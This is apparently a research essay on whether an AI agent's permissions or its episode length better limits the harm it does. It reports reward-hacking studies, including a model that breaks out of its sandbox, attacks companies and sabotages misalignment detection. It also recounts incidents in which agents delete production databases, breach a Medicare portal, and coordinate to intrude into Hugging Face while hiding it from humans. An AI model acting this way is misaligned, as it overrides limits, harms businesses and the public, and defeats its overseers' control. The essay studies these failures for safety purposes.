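Developers can look for this kind of motive by changing an agent's access while keeping its episode short. In the honest tests mentioned earlier, which Carlsmith credits to Karnofsky, developers truthfully tell the model that bad behaviour will earn a high reward. One version gives the model control over the whole process that assigns its reward. Unlike traps, these tests don't depend on fooling the model about its situation.

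A developer might run the same twenty-action task twice in a sealed container. In the first run, the agent can only read the file that holds its score. In the second, it can also edit the file, and the developer truthfully tells it that an edited score will count. The number of actions stays the same, so a difference in behaviour across many such pairs of runs would show how the agent responds to being able to edit its score. If a reward-seeker believed the developer, it would give itself the maximum score. Because the container is sealed, the test can reveal this motive without allowing much harm.

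The agent may doubt that editing its score will raise its reward, though. Redwood Research notes that it might expect developers to interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and then train against what it did. If the agent thinks an edited score has a 30 per cent chance of standing, editing has an expected reward of 0.30, so honest work with a 40 per cent chance of success is better. A model that leaves the score file alone might be well behaved, or it might be a schemer or a reward-seeker that doubts the edit would stand.

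Developers can earn trust by keeping their promises, but they can make the test useless by relying on it too often. If they train a model to pass, it may learn only that such offers are false. If they discard every model that fails, they will tend to keep models that don't believe the offers or that want to be deployed. Mallen writes that companies in a race must choose between using a visibly misaligned model, training away the warning signs and falling behind.

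### What trained models have done

Cheating for reward is common, but rates vary widely. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models on security tasks and caught all of them cheating. Most wouldn't admit it when asked. The Gray Swan tests that Faisal describes put each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent.

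These rates measure reward hacking (getting reward by a route the developers didn't intend), not motive. A model can cheat out of habit, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly if it thinks the grader will reward that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about the grader in order to separate habit from motive. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second, so rates of 80 and 30 per cent would give a gap of 50 percentage points. A large gap means that the model follows the grader over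 the other authority when the two disagree.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. These results are direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend on beliefs about reward. They don't show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so they can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer.

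OpenAI found a similar trend in behaviour over the training runs behind the July incident. Cheating rose, and in one run so did out-of-bounds probing of computer systems. The models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders, but OpenAI saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers. The models may have respected the limits because they were stated, or because the instructions helped them predict what the grader would punish.

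OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, gives a somewhat different account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a Redwood Research employee. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR drew on about 1,300 transcripts, but relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Its account of the motive is convincing, because agents that could already produce the answers had little need to steal them.

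Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a pure reward-seeker. Several risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Many of them had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but that doesn't explain why they volunteered. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help peers, and OpenAI suspects that this came from training in which agents earned reward by working together.

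Anthropic's four incidents also suggest mixed motives. In all of them, a configuration error connected Claude models to the real internet during security exercises. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and attributes the behaviour partly to "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to keep pursuing a task. When researchers reran parts of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An agent that cared only about reward would respond this way only if it took the clues as information about its reward. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to deter, and stopped only when the evidence that its targets were real became unambiguous.

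Models might also aim to look successful, regardless of the actual reward. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* calls this apparent-success-seeking, and suggests that a model could learn it in training environments that reward it and carry it over to ordinary work. An apparent-success-seeker would use many of the same forbidden routes, but might keep using them even when it knew nobody was assigning a reward.

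In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to hack its reward, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme. The model learned to cheat, and also became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, when the researchers had the final model work on their own project's code, it tried in 12 per cent of cases to weaken their ability to detect reward hacking and other misalignment. Misalignment didn't rise in a comparison run that penalised hacking, which suggests that learning to cheat was responsible. Sabotaging safety research is more like what one would expect from a schemer than from an agent that cares only about its current score. The experiment therefore shows that reward hacking can lead to other harmful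 motives, and that a developer who finds a model cheating shouldn't assume that its goals are limited to the episode.

The later experiment produced a model much closer to a pure reward-seeker. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model, "Hacker-Opus", on 80 real training environments known to be hackable. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. In one test, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared real and attacked it anyway. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

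Hacker-Opus appeared aligned where there was no clear grader or no harmful way to score well. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, research sabotage or concern for reward beyond the episode. The version before training on hackable tasks never made an unauthorised attack. The experiment shows that reward hacking can produce a model willing to do serious harm for a score on its current task. But Qi and colleagues chose the environments because they were hackable, so the experiment doesn't show how often a developer who tries to prevent hacking would end up with such a model.

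## Short tasks in a sandbox and short tasks with real permissions

The companies that Hacker-Opus attacked were simulated, so nobody lost anything. The same commands could have damaged real businesses in the same number of actions if Hacker-Opus had sent them over a live connection.

Everyday tasks show the same contrast. Suppose a developer gives an agent three jobs, each limited to twelve actions: fix a bug in a booking website, find out how much a government spends on a certain medicine, and buy an office chair. The developer runs each job twice with identical instructions, first in a sealed sandbox and then with real permissions.

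### Three tasks, each done twice

In the first run, the agent works on the bug in a sandbox that holds a copy of the website's code and a database of invented customers. It reads the error message, opens a configuration file, decides that one table has the wrong format and, on its fifth action, deletes the table to rebuild it. The developer restores a saved copy of the machine and loses a few minutes. In the second run, the configuration file holds the password for the live database. The agent takes the same five actions, and real customers lose their bookings. If the backups are in the same place, one more command can delete them too.

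For the research question, the sandbox holds saved web pages and has no outside connection, so the worst the agent can do is give a false answer that sounds right. With an open network, it can also break into a website that holds the figure or post confidential notes from the task on a public forum.

In the sandbox, the agent buys the chair from an imitation shop with play money. In the second run, it controls an account holding $3,000. The chair should cost $150, but the agent could send the whole balance to a fraudulent seller in one action.

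| Task, with twelve actions | Worst outcome in the sandbox | Worst outcome with real permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | The developer accepts a harmful change to the code | The agent deletes or leaks the live customer database |
| Answer a research question | Somebody acts on a false answer | The agent breaks into other people's systems or publishes private data |
| Buy an office chair | The buyer learns nothing useful | The agent spends the whole account |

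An agent in a sandbox can still do some harm because the developer keeps its work, and discarding that work would defeat the purpose of the task. But a person has to accept the work before it can do harm, and a reviewer can read a twelve-line change first. An agent with real permissions can delete a live table without any review unless the developer has set up an approval step.

Sandboxing also limits some tasks more than others. An agent can fix most bugs on a copy of the code, and it can answer many research questions from saved pages, although the pages go out of date. Buying a chair takes real money, so the developer has to narrow the permission instead of removing it, for example by allowing a single payment of up to $200 to an approved seller. The agent can still take all twelve actions, but the most it can lose falls from $3,000 to $200.

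This comparison is biased towards affordances because it contrasts a very strict limit on them with a generous grant, while keeping the number of actions at twelve. Comparing no actions with twelve, with live credentials in both cases, would make duration look just as decisive. The three tasks therefore support a narrower conclusion, that a short task isn't safe merely because it is short, and real accidents also support this conclusion.

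### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, where developers test changes before releasing them.

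The agent ran into a problem with a credential. Botcrawl reports that the agent then searched files that weren't part of the task and found a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. With a single request that took about nine seconds, the agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held both the live customer database and its recent backups.

Reports differ on how the agent got this power. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS had let the agent work with production-level access, meaning access to the live system. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* summarises the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, in which the agent found a token that the company hadn't realised would allow such a deletion. Crane's account is the better guide to what PocketOS meant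 to grant, but TechSpot's fairly describes what the agent could do, since the agent could read the file that held the token.

The nine seconds cover only the deletion, not the earlier steps in which the agent hit an error, searched through files and read the token. A strict enough limit on actions might have stopped it before it found the token. But a token that couldn't delete volumes would have prevented the loss however long the agent ran, and backups stored elsewhere would have made the deletion much less serious.

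Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that, according to Crane and Railway, the data has since been restored. The recovery came too late for any rental business that needed its bookings that weekend. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reports that some customers had run their whole operation on PocketOS for five years and couldn't open their stores without it.

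### Other mistaken deletions

An agent can also be wrong about whether it is in a sandbox. In July 2026, one reportedly mistook a live database for a test database. Deleting test data is often good practice, so an agent that makes this mistake can do great damage while following sensible habits. It may have the same instructions and take the same number of actions as it would in a real test.

Speed makes such mistakes harder to interrupt. In September 2026, an agent reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that rate, a person who takes ten seconds to notice the problem and press stop loses more than 4,600 files.

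Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a November 2025 case in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named ~ and later tried to delete it. On a command line, an unquoted tilde (~) means the user's home folder, which usually holds all of that person's files, so the command deleted the home folder instead. In a disposable sandbox, the same command would have deleted nothing of value.

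Docker also describes what happened when the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder of family photos covering 15 years, containing between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The limit was only an instruction, and the software let the agent delete much more.

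### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research task much like the one about medicine spending. OpenAI and the Australian government have each described what happened.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the statement at length. A model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but it had difficulty finding them and then found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. There it ran commands, wrote files and retrieved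 internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says that the model was looking for the original figure throughout, and that its review found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI's first account was milder. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes the email that OpenAI sent to Services Australia on 10 September. In it, OpenAI said the model had found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. OpenAI also said the model had read parts of some program files and created "a small test file". The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement 18 days later says the model retrieved some.

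The government's account comes mostly from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that he dated the access to 18 June. Information Age puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Albanese described an agent that tried different techniques until it got into the portal (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files, and said it had no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network. Albanese said nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

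Australian officials also said that the agent had written files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted on 24 September that OpenAI's published account didn't confirm this. OpenAI confirmed it in a statement four days later.

The government and OpenAI now agree on the main facts, but outsiders can't check the details. The government commissioned a rapid review of the incident but, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published only the 18 recommendations, on 10 November, and withheld the findings. In its release, the government refers to a "rogue AI agent" that infiltrated its websites, while OpenAI calls the incident unintentional. Both descriptions can be true, because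 the model could have deliberately got around a barrier without OpenAI intending it to.

What the model could do at other agencies depended heavily on each website's security. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to bypass the access controls, and OpenAI believes that they obtained only public material. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve aggregate survey statistics and details of how the reporting system was set up. A crime-mapping tool in New South Wales supplied its own credentials to visitors' browsers and returned operational logs when the model queried it. OpenAI says that its agents didn't access records about individuals at any of these agencies. OpenAI could hardly have listed in advance everything that an open network connection would let the agents do.

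According to Information Age, the agent tried the Institute of Health and Welfare first and turned to the Medicare portal after failing there. If OpenAI had stopped it at the first failed attempt, the portal breach wouldn't have happened, so episode length mattered as well as access. Cutting off the internet, however, would have prevented both attempts. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

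The table brings together the cases for which the sources describe the access involved.

| Case | Task | Reported length | Access that made it possible | Damage and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a staging environment | Nine seconds for the deletion | A hosting token in a file outside the task | Live database and backups deleted; 30 hours of disruption; data restored |
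| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Find spending on skin medicines | Within about an hour, from the published timeline | An internet connection and a flaw in the portal | Non-public files and credentials taken and files written, by OpenAI's account; no known access to patient records; the agency began security repairs in September |
| Home folder, November 2025 | Remove a wrongly named folder | One command | Power to delete anything in the user's account | Home folder deleted |
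| Family photos, early 2026 | Organise a desktop | Several terminal commands | A terminal that could delete more than the user had allowed | 15,000 to 27,000 files deleted |

Services Australia can repair the flaw in its portal, but it can't undo the model's copying of files. A deleted database can be restored if a good backup exists, so the deletion may be the most reversible case in the table, even though it is the most dramatic.

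### Accidents, motives and selection

We can infer little from these cases about what the agents wanted. A confused agent trying only to help its user could have deleted the PocketOS volume. The PocketOS agent later wrote a confession, but The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. A model that explains its behaviour afterwards may just produce a plausible story. The Medicare case looks more like reward-seeking, because the model was in training or evaluation, honest work had stalled and it could get the answer by a forbidden route. But a learned habit of persistence would produce the same behaviour.

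Accidents are better evidence of what an agent could do than of what it would choose to do. If an agent destroys a database by mistake in a few actions, an equally capable agent with the same access could destroy it on purpose in no more actions. The loss therefore gives a rough minimum for V(A, H), the worst expected harm within the agent's reach. The loss doesn't help us estimate D(A, H), the harm a reward-seeker would choose.

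Publicity probably also skews the sample of famous cases toward fast, visible harms, which are the ones that make affordances look most important. Crane's post about PocketOS had more than 6.8 million views within days, and Leib's report, like most of the others, features the nine seconds prominently. An agent that slightly corrupted a company's records every day for six weeks would make a less striking story, and the company might never trace the errors to it.

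The Medicare breach shows how easily people can miss a quieter case. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, while reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI began that review after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It told Services Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. In Coker's report, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security argues that if such a well-resourced laboratory can't watch its own agents in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

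Compulsory reporting would give researchers a more representative set of cases. The Australian review recommends that the government consider requiring developers to report AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, within a fixed time. Even a complete list of incidents would leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### How often agents do something irreversible

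Usage data can supply some of those missing runs. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, about 8,000 (0.8 per cent) appeared irreversible. Most were probably harmless, since the category includes sending an email to a customer.

About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. That leaves roughly 200,000 calls from agents with no apparent safeguard. If irreversible calls were as likely as any others to have one, about 1,600 of them had none:

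998,481 × 0.008 × 0.20 ≈ 1,600

The published percentages can't confirm this because they don't show how often the two conditions occur together, which is the number that matters for safety. That number could be anywhere from zero to all 8,000. Anthropic also warns that some calls may have been simulated, that its model often overestimated how closely people were involved, and that customers may have safeguards the company can't see.

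Anthropic's sampling method also makes it hard to compare short and long tasks. It sampled individual calls, so an agent that makes many calls counts for more. Suppose one agent makes 100 calls per run and another makes two, and each run includes one irreversible call. If both agents run equally often, only 2 calls in every 102 are irreversible, or about 2 per cent, although every run contains one. Short tasks with powerful tools contribute few calls and so hardly affect the average. Anthropic also can't reliably link its customers' calls into sessions, so it can't tell from this data whether longer sessions do more damage.

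Anthropic can link them for Claude Code, its own product. A separate Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It examined how people work with the agent and what their tasks are worth, but the same sessions could also help to measure accidents. By the statistical "rule of three", if *n* independent trials contain no instance of an event, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. If a search of the 400,000 sessions found no destroyed databases, that would suggest a rate below about 1 in 130,000. At that upper limit, ten million sessions could still include about 75 destroyed databases.

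Another weakness of usage data is that access and length change together. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Complex tasks also tend to need more steps. If they caused more harm, nobody could tell from these figures whether the extra steps or the weaker supervision was the cause.

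Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switch to full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so more than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic reasonably sees this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

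Approval restricts what the agent can do, while interruption restricts how long it can continue. Interruption works well against harm that accumulates but does little against a deletion that takes one request. An experienced PocketOS engineer watching the screen could have stopped the agent while it searched for a token, but would have had almost no chance once it sent the request.

### Varying access and length separately

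In a direct experiment, researchers would give the same model the same tasks in a replica of a company, with invented customers and play money. They would randomly assign each run either lower access (a copy of the replica's database) or higher access (a credential for the main one), and a limit of either 20 or 200 actions. After each run, an assessor who didn't know which combination the agent had received would estimate the cost of repairing the damage.

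The average damage per run might look like this, with invented figures:

| | 20 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the database | $0 | $1,000 |
| Credential for the main database | $50,000 | $60,000 |

Adding the credential raises the damage by $50,000 in short runs and $59,000 in long ones, an average of $54,500. Lengthening the run by 180 actions raises it by $1,000 without the credential and $10,000 with it, an average of $5,500, or about a tenth of the average increase from adding the credential.

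Now suppose that long runs with only a copy of the database caused $45,000 of damage instead of $1,000, because the agents used their extra actions to find a credential. The average effect of access falls to $32,500, and that of length rises to $27,500. Access now adds $50,000 of damage in short runs but only $15,000 in long ones. A drop like that would suggest that agents were using the extra time to obtain access that the researchers had withheld, and it would not be visible from the averages alone.

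The answer depends on which levels of length and access the researchers compare. They could make either factor look more important by testing its extremes, as happened with access in the three tasks. A fairer experiment would use the ranges of length and access found in practice. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code turns give a starting point for length, although the researchers would have to convert clock time into actions. For access, they would need a similar survey of the permissions companies give their agents.

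Researchers would also have to run the experiment with two sets of instructions. Under the first, they would tell the agent to do its ordinary work and reward success, which would measure the harm it chooses to do. Under the second, they would tell it to cause as much damage as possible, which would give an estimate of the harm it could do. If the agent did no harm under the first set, the reason might be good motives or a lack of opportunity, and the second set would help to tell these apart.

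The harm an agent does also depends on how long it expects to run. An agent that expects 200 actions may spend the first 20 preparing, and so do little harm if the researchers stop it there, while one that knows it has only 20 may take a shortcut right away. To test this, the researchers could announce the limit in half of the short runs and stop the others without warning.

Some models would probably suspect a test. A credential left in plain view may look like a trap, so suspicion might be strongest in the runs with the most access. The experiment would then understate the effect of access. The researchers could reduce this problem by copying the clutter of a real company, where forgotten credentials are common. Measuring rare accidents would also require many runs. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without an accident would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 1,000, and testing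 four combinations would take 12,000 runs for each set of instructions.

The researchers should also count how many tasks the agents complete, because a developer has to weigh each limit against the work it prevents. In the first set of invented results, an agent with the credential and 200 actions does $60,000 of damage. Removing the credential prevents $59,000 of that damage, and cutting the run to 20 actions prevents $10,000. If the agent completes two fewer tasks in every hundred without the credential and forty fewer with the shorter run, the developer should start by removing the credential.

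## How longer episodes let an agent gain access it was not given

Removing a credential protects a database only if the agent can't find another way in. A list of permissions describes the access an agent starts with, but the agent can acquire more as it works. This is the most serious objection to the view that tools and permissions matter more than episode length. If agents gain access by searching for it, giving an agent more time also gives it a better chance of getting access that nobody approved.

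The objection concerns the harm ceiling, C(A), which covers every plan an agent could carry out starting from affordances A, including plans that begin by finding a password or a flaw in the sandbox. The ceiling therefore depends on the agent's reachable capabilities, and in a real sandbox with undiscovered flaws it may be enormous from the first action. Affordances still fix the ceiling in that case, but knowing this is not very useful, because how close the agent comes to the ceiling depends on how long it can search.

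### The chance of finding a way in

Suppose every action has the same small chance, p, of giving the agent some new access, whatever happened before. One action gains nothing with probability 1 − p, so H actions in a row gain nothing with probability (1 − p)^H. The chance of gaining access at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^H

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance grows like this:

| Actions | Chance of gaining new access |
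|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

An agent that almost certainly stays within its permissions on a short task will probably exceed them on a long enough one.

The invoice agent shows how this increases the possible harm. Its payment tool limited the loss to $10,000 a day. Suppose each action also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a forgotten password for an account holding $2 million. Ignoring the few actions needed to make the payments, the worst expected loss in a day is about $20,000 if the agent takes 50 actions and $1.27 million if it takes 10,000, even though its list of permissions is the same in both cases.

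Affordances still matter in this model because they affect p. When the overall chance is small, it is roughly p × H, so halving p reduces it about as much as halving the number of actions, H. A developer can lower p by deleting old passwords or closing a network connection. In a perfectly sealed sandbox, p is zero, so extra actions do not raise the chance of gaining access.

A longer episode can also make searching for extra access more worthwhile. A reward-seeker with ten actions probably needs them all for its task. With ten thousand, it can use five hundred to look for a shortcut and still have time to exploit it. Extra time can therefore increase the harm the agent chooses to do as well as the harm it could do.

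### Why the chances are not constant or independent

Real searches are less regular, partly because the sandbox may have no opening. Suppose there is an even chance that it has none, and that otherwise each action has a 2 in 10,000 chance of success. The first action still has a 1 in 10,000 chance overall, and 50 actions still give about 0.5 per cent. But 10,000 actions now give only 43 per cent, and the chance can never exceed 50 per cent, however many actions the agent takes. After 10,000 failures, there is an 88 per cent chance that the sandbox has no opening.

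An agent's chance of success on each attempt may fall over an episode if the agent tries its best ideas first, or rise as it learns from failures, for example when an error message reveals which software a server runs. Defenders can also lower that chance by fixing the flaw or stopping the agent, since thousands of failed attempts are easier to notice than one.

The simple model is most misleading when one piece of access leads to another. Suppose a theft requires two openings in sequence, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the next one. With 50 actions, the agent finds both in about one episode in 82,000. With 10,000 actions, it finds both in 26 per cent of episodes. Having 200 times as many actions makes the agent about 127 times as likely to find one opening, but more than 20,000 times as likely to find both. Short episodes therefore protect much better against thefts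 that require a long sequence of openings than against those that require only one.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents gaining access that nobody gave them. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gave an agent a program with a known flaw and asked it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR reports that the instructions ruled out any other method. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so this rule made many of the tasks impossible.

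Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with a command line and other ordinary programming tools. It had no direct internet connection and wasn't supposed to be able to contact other agents, but it could install software from an internal package store that OpenAI ran for its agents. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

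The contact between agents had begun two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing file on 12 May left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes, then added their own. They used the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, agents had found a way through the store to the internet, partly by using information that others had posted.

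On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity grew so heavy that the store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, erased their notes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different flaw and had a new message board running the same day.

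Hugging Face later reconstructed the campaign from its records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up a base outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's systems and spreading through them |
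| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and private code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying out data and trying to keep access |

The agents took 17,613 actions in total. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the campaign at about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the successful ones built on one another.

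On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, took credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

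Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents did alter one private code repository, but their change never reached the live service. They could have done much more harm with the access they had.

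Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible until 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### What the agents were thinking

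About 1,200 agents used the main message board during the period METR studied, and about 700 joined the attack. The main aim, according to METR, was to get around the scorer that the agents thought would check their methods. To see why individual agents took part, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. One agent could have several motives:

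| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, so the exact numbers matter less than the general pattern. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, but they hoped to find something useful and share it.

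The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none of them did.

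The attack was also unnecessary. METR says that within four hours of finding one another, the agents had a method of producing the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted these flags for full marks. They kept going because they believed the flags would not earn full marks. If their runs had ended that evening, many of them might have cheated on the test without attacking anyone.

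### How much the opening and the extra time mattered

The package store is the best evidence in this case that tools and permissions matter. Without it, these agents would have had no message board and no route to the internet, and they could only have worked on the programs they were given, however long they ran. "Can install software" would have looked harmless on a list of permissions. OpenAI has since removed the store from this environment and tightened the limits on what agents can connect to, which suggests that it also sees access as a central part of the problem.

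But the agents didn't start with credentials for Hugging Face, or even an internet connection. They had to find both, and most of their attempts failed. OpenAI closed one route out of the store in early July, and the agents found another within days. The main difficulty with relying on restrictions alone is that an agent with enough time may find access the developer doesn't know about and so can't remove.

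OpenAI also has more direct evidence that time mattered. It varied how much reasoning its agents could use, and those allowed to work for longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the message board. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main board. All the agents had similar access, so access can't explain why only some joined. Task difficulty clearly played a part too, and OpenAI doesn't say whether agents with large and small reasoning allowances worked on the same mix of tasks. Comparing them on identical tasks would separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

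The main message board came from a long run. METR traces it to an agent called PHASEONE10841, which discovered that it could write to the store. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it asked other agents for help. A one-hour limit would have stopped that agent before it posted anything, but it might not have prevented the attack, since other agents had started a less popular board about five hours earlier.

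The attack also slowed when runs ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR couldn't determine why. Activity then fell considerably, well before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Some agents may have given up because the break-in had revealed little about the scorer, but losing every leading coordinator must have made the work harder to continue.

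The July case therefore supports a weaker version of the claim that tools and permissions, rather than episode length, limit harm. Closing the store completely would have prevented this attack however long the agents ran. But because the sandbox was imperfect, running for longer let the agents turn a small opening into control of another company's machines.

### When many episodes add up to one

OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, so under Redwood Research's definition the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to many separate episodes. The 17,613 actions Hugging Face counted average only about 25 per agent. The actions were surely spread very unevenly, and the count leaves out most of what the agents did in their own sandboxes, where they often ran for days. Still, the average shows that the number of actions in one episode may be a poor measure of the effort behind an attack.

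If N agents take H actions each and share whatever they find, the chance that the group gains new access becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(N × H)

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining an agent access it was not given, an agent with 50 actions has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding. If 200 such agents make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, the same as for one agent with 10,000 actions. But copies of one model may all try the same thing, so 200 of them could achieve little more than one. They can avoid wasting actions in this way by telling one another what has already failed.

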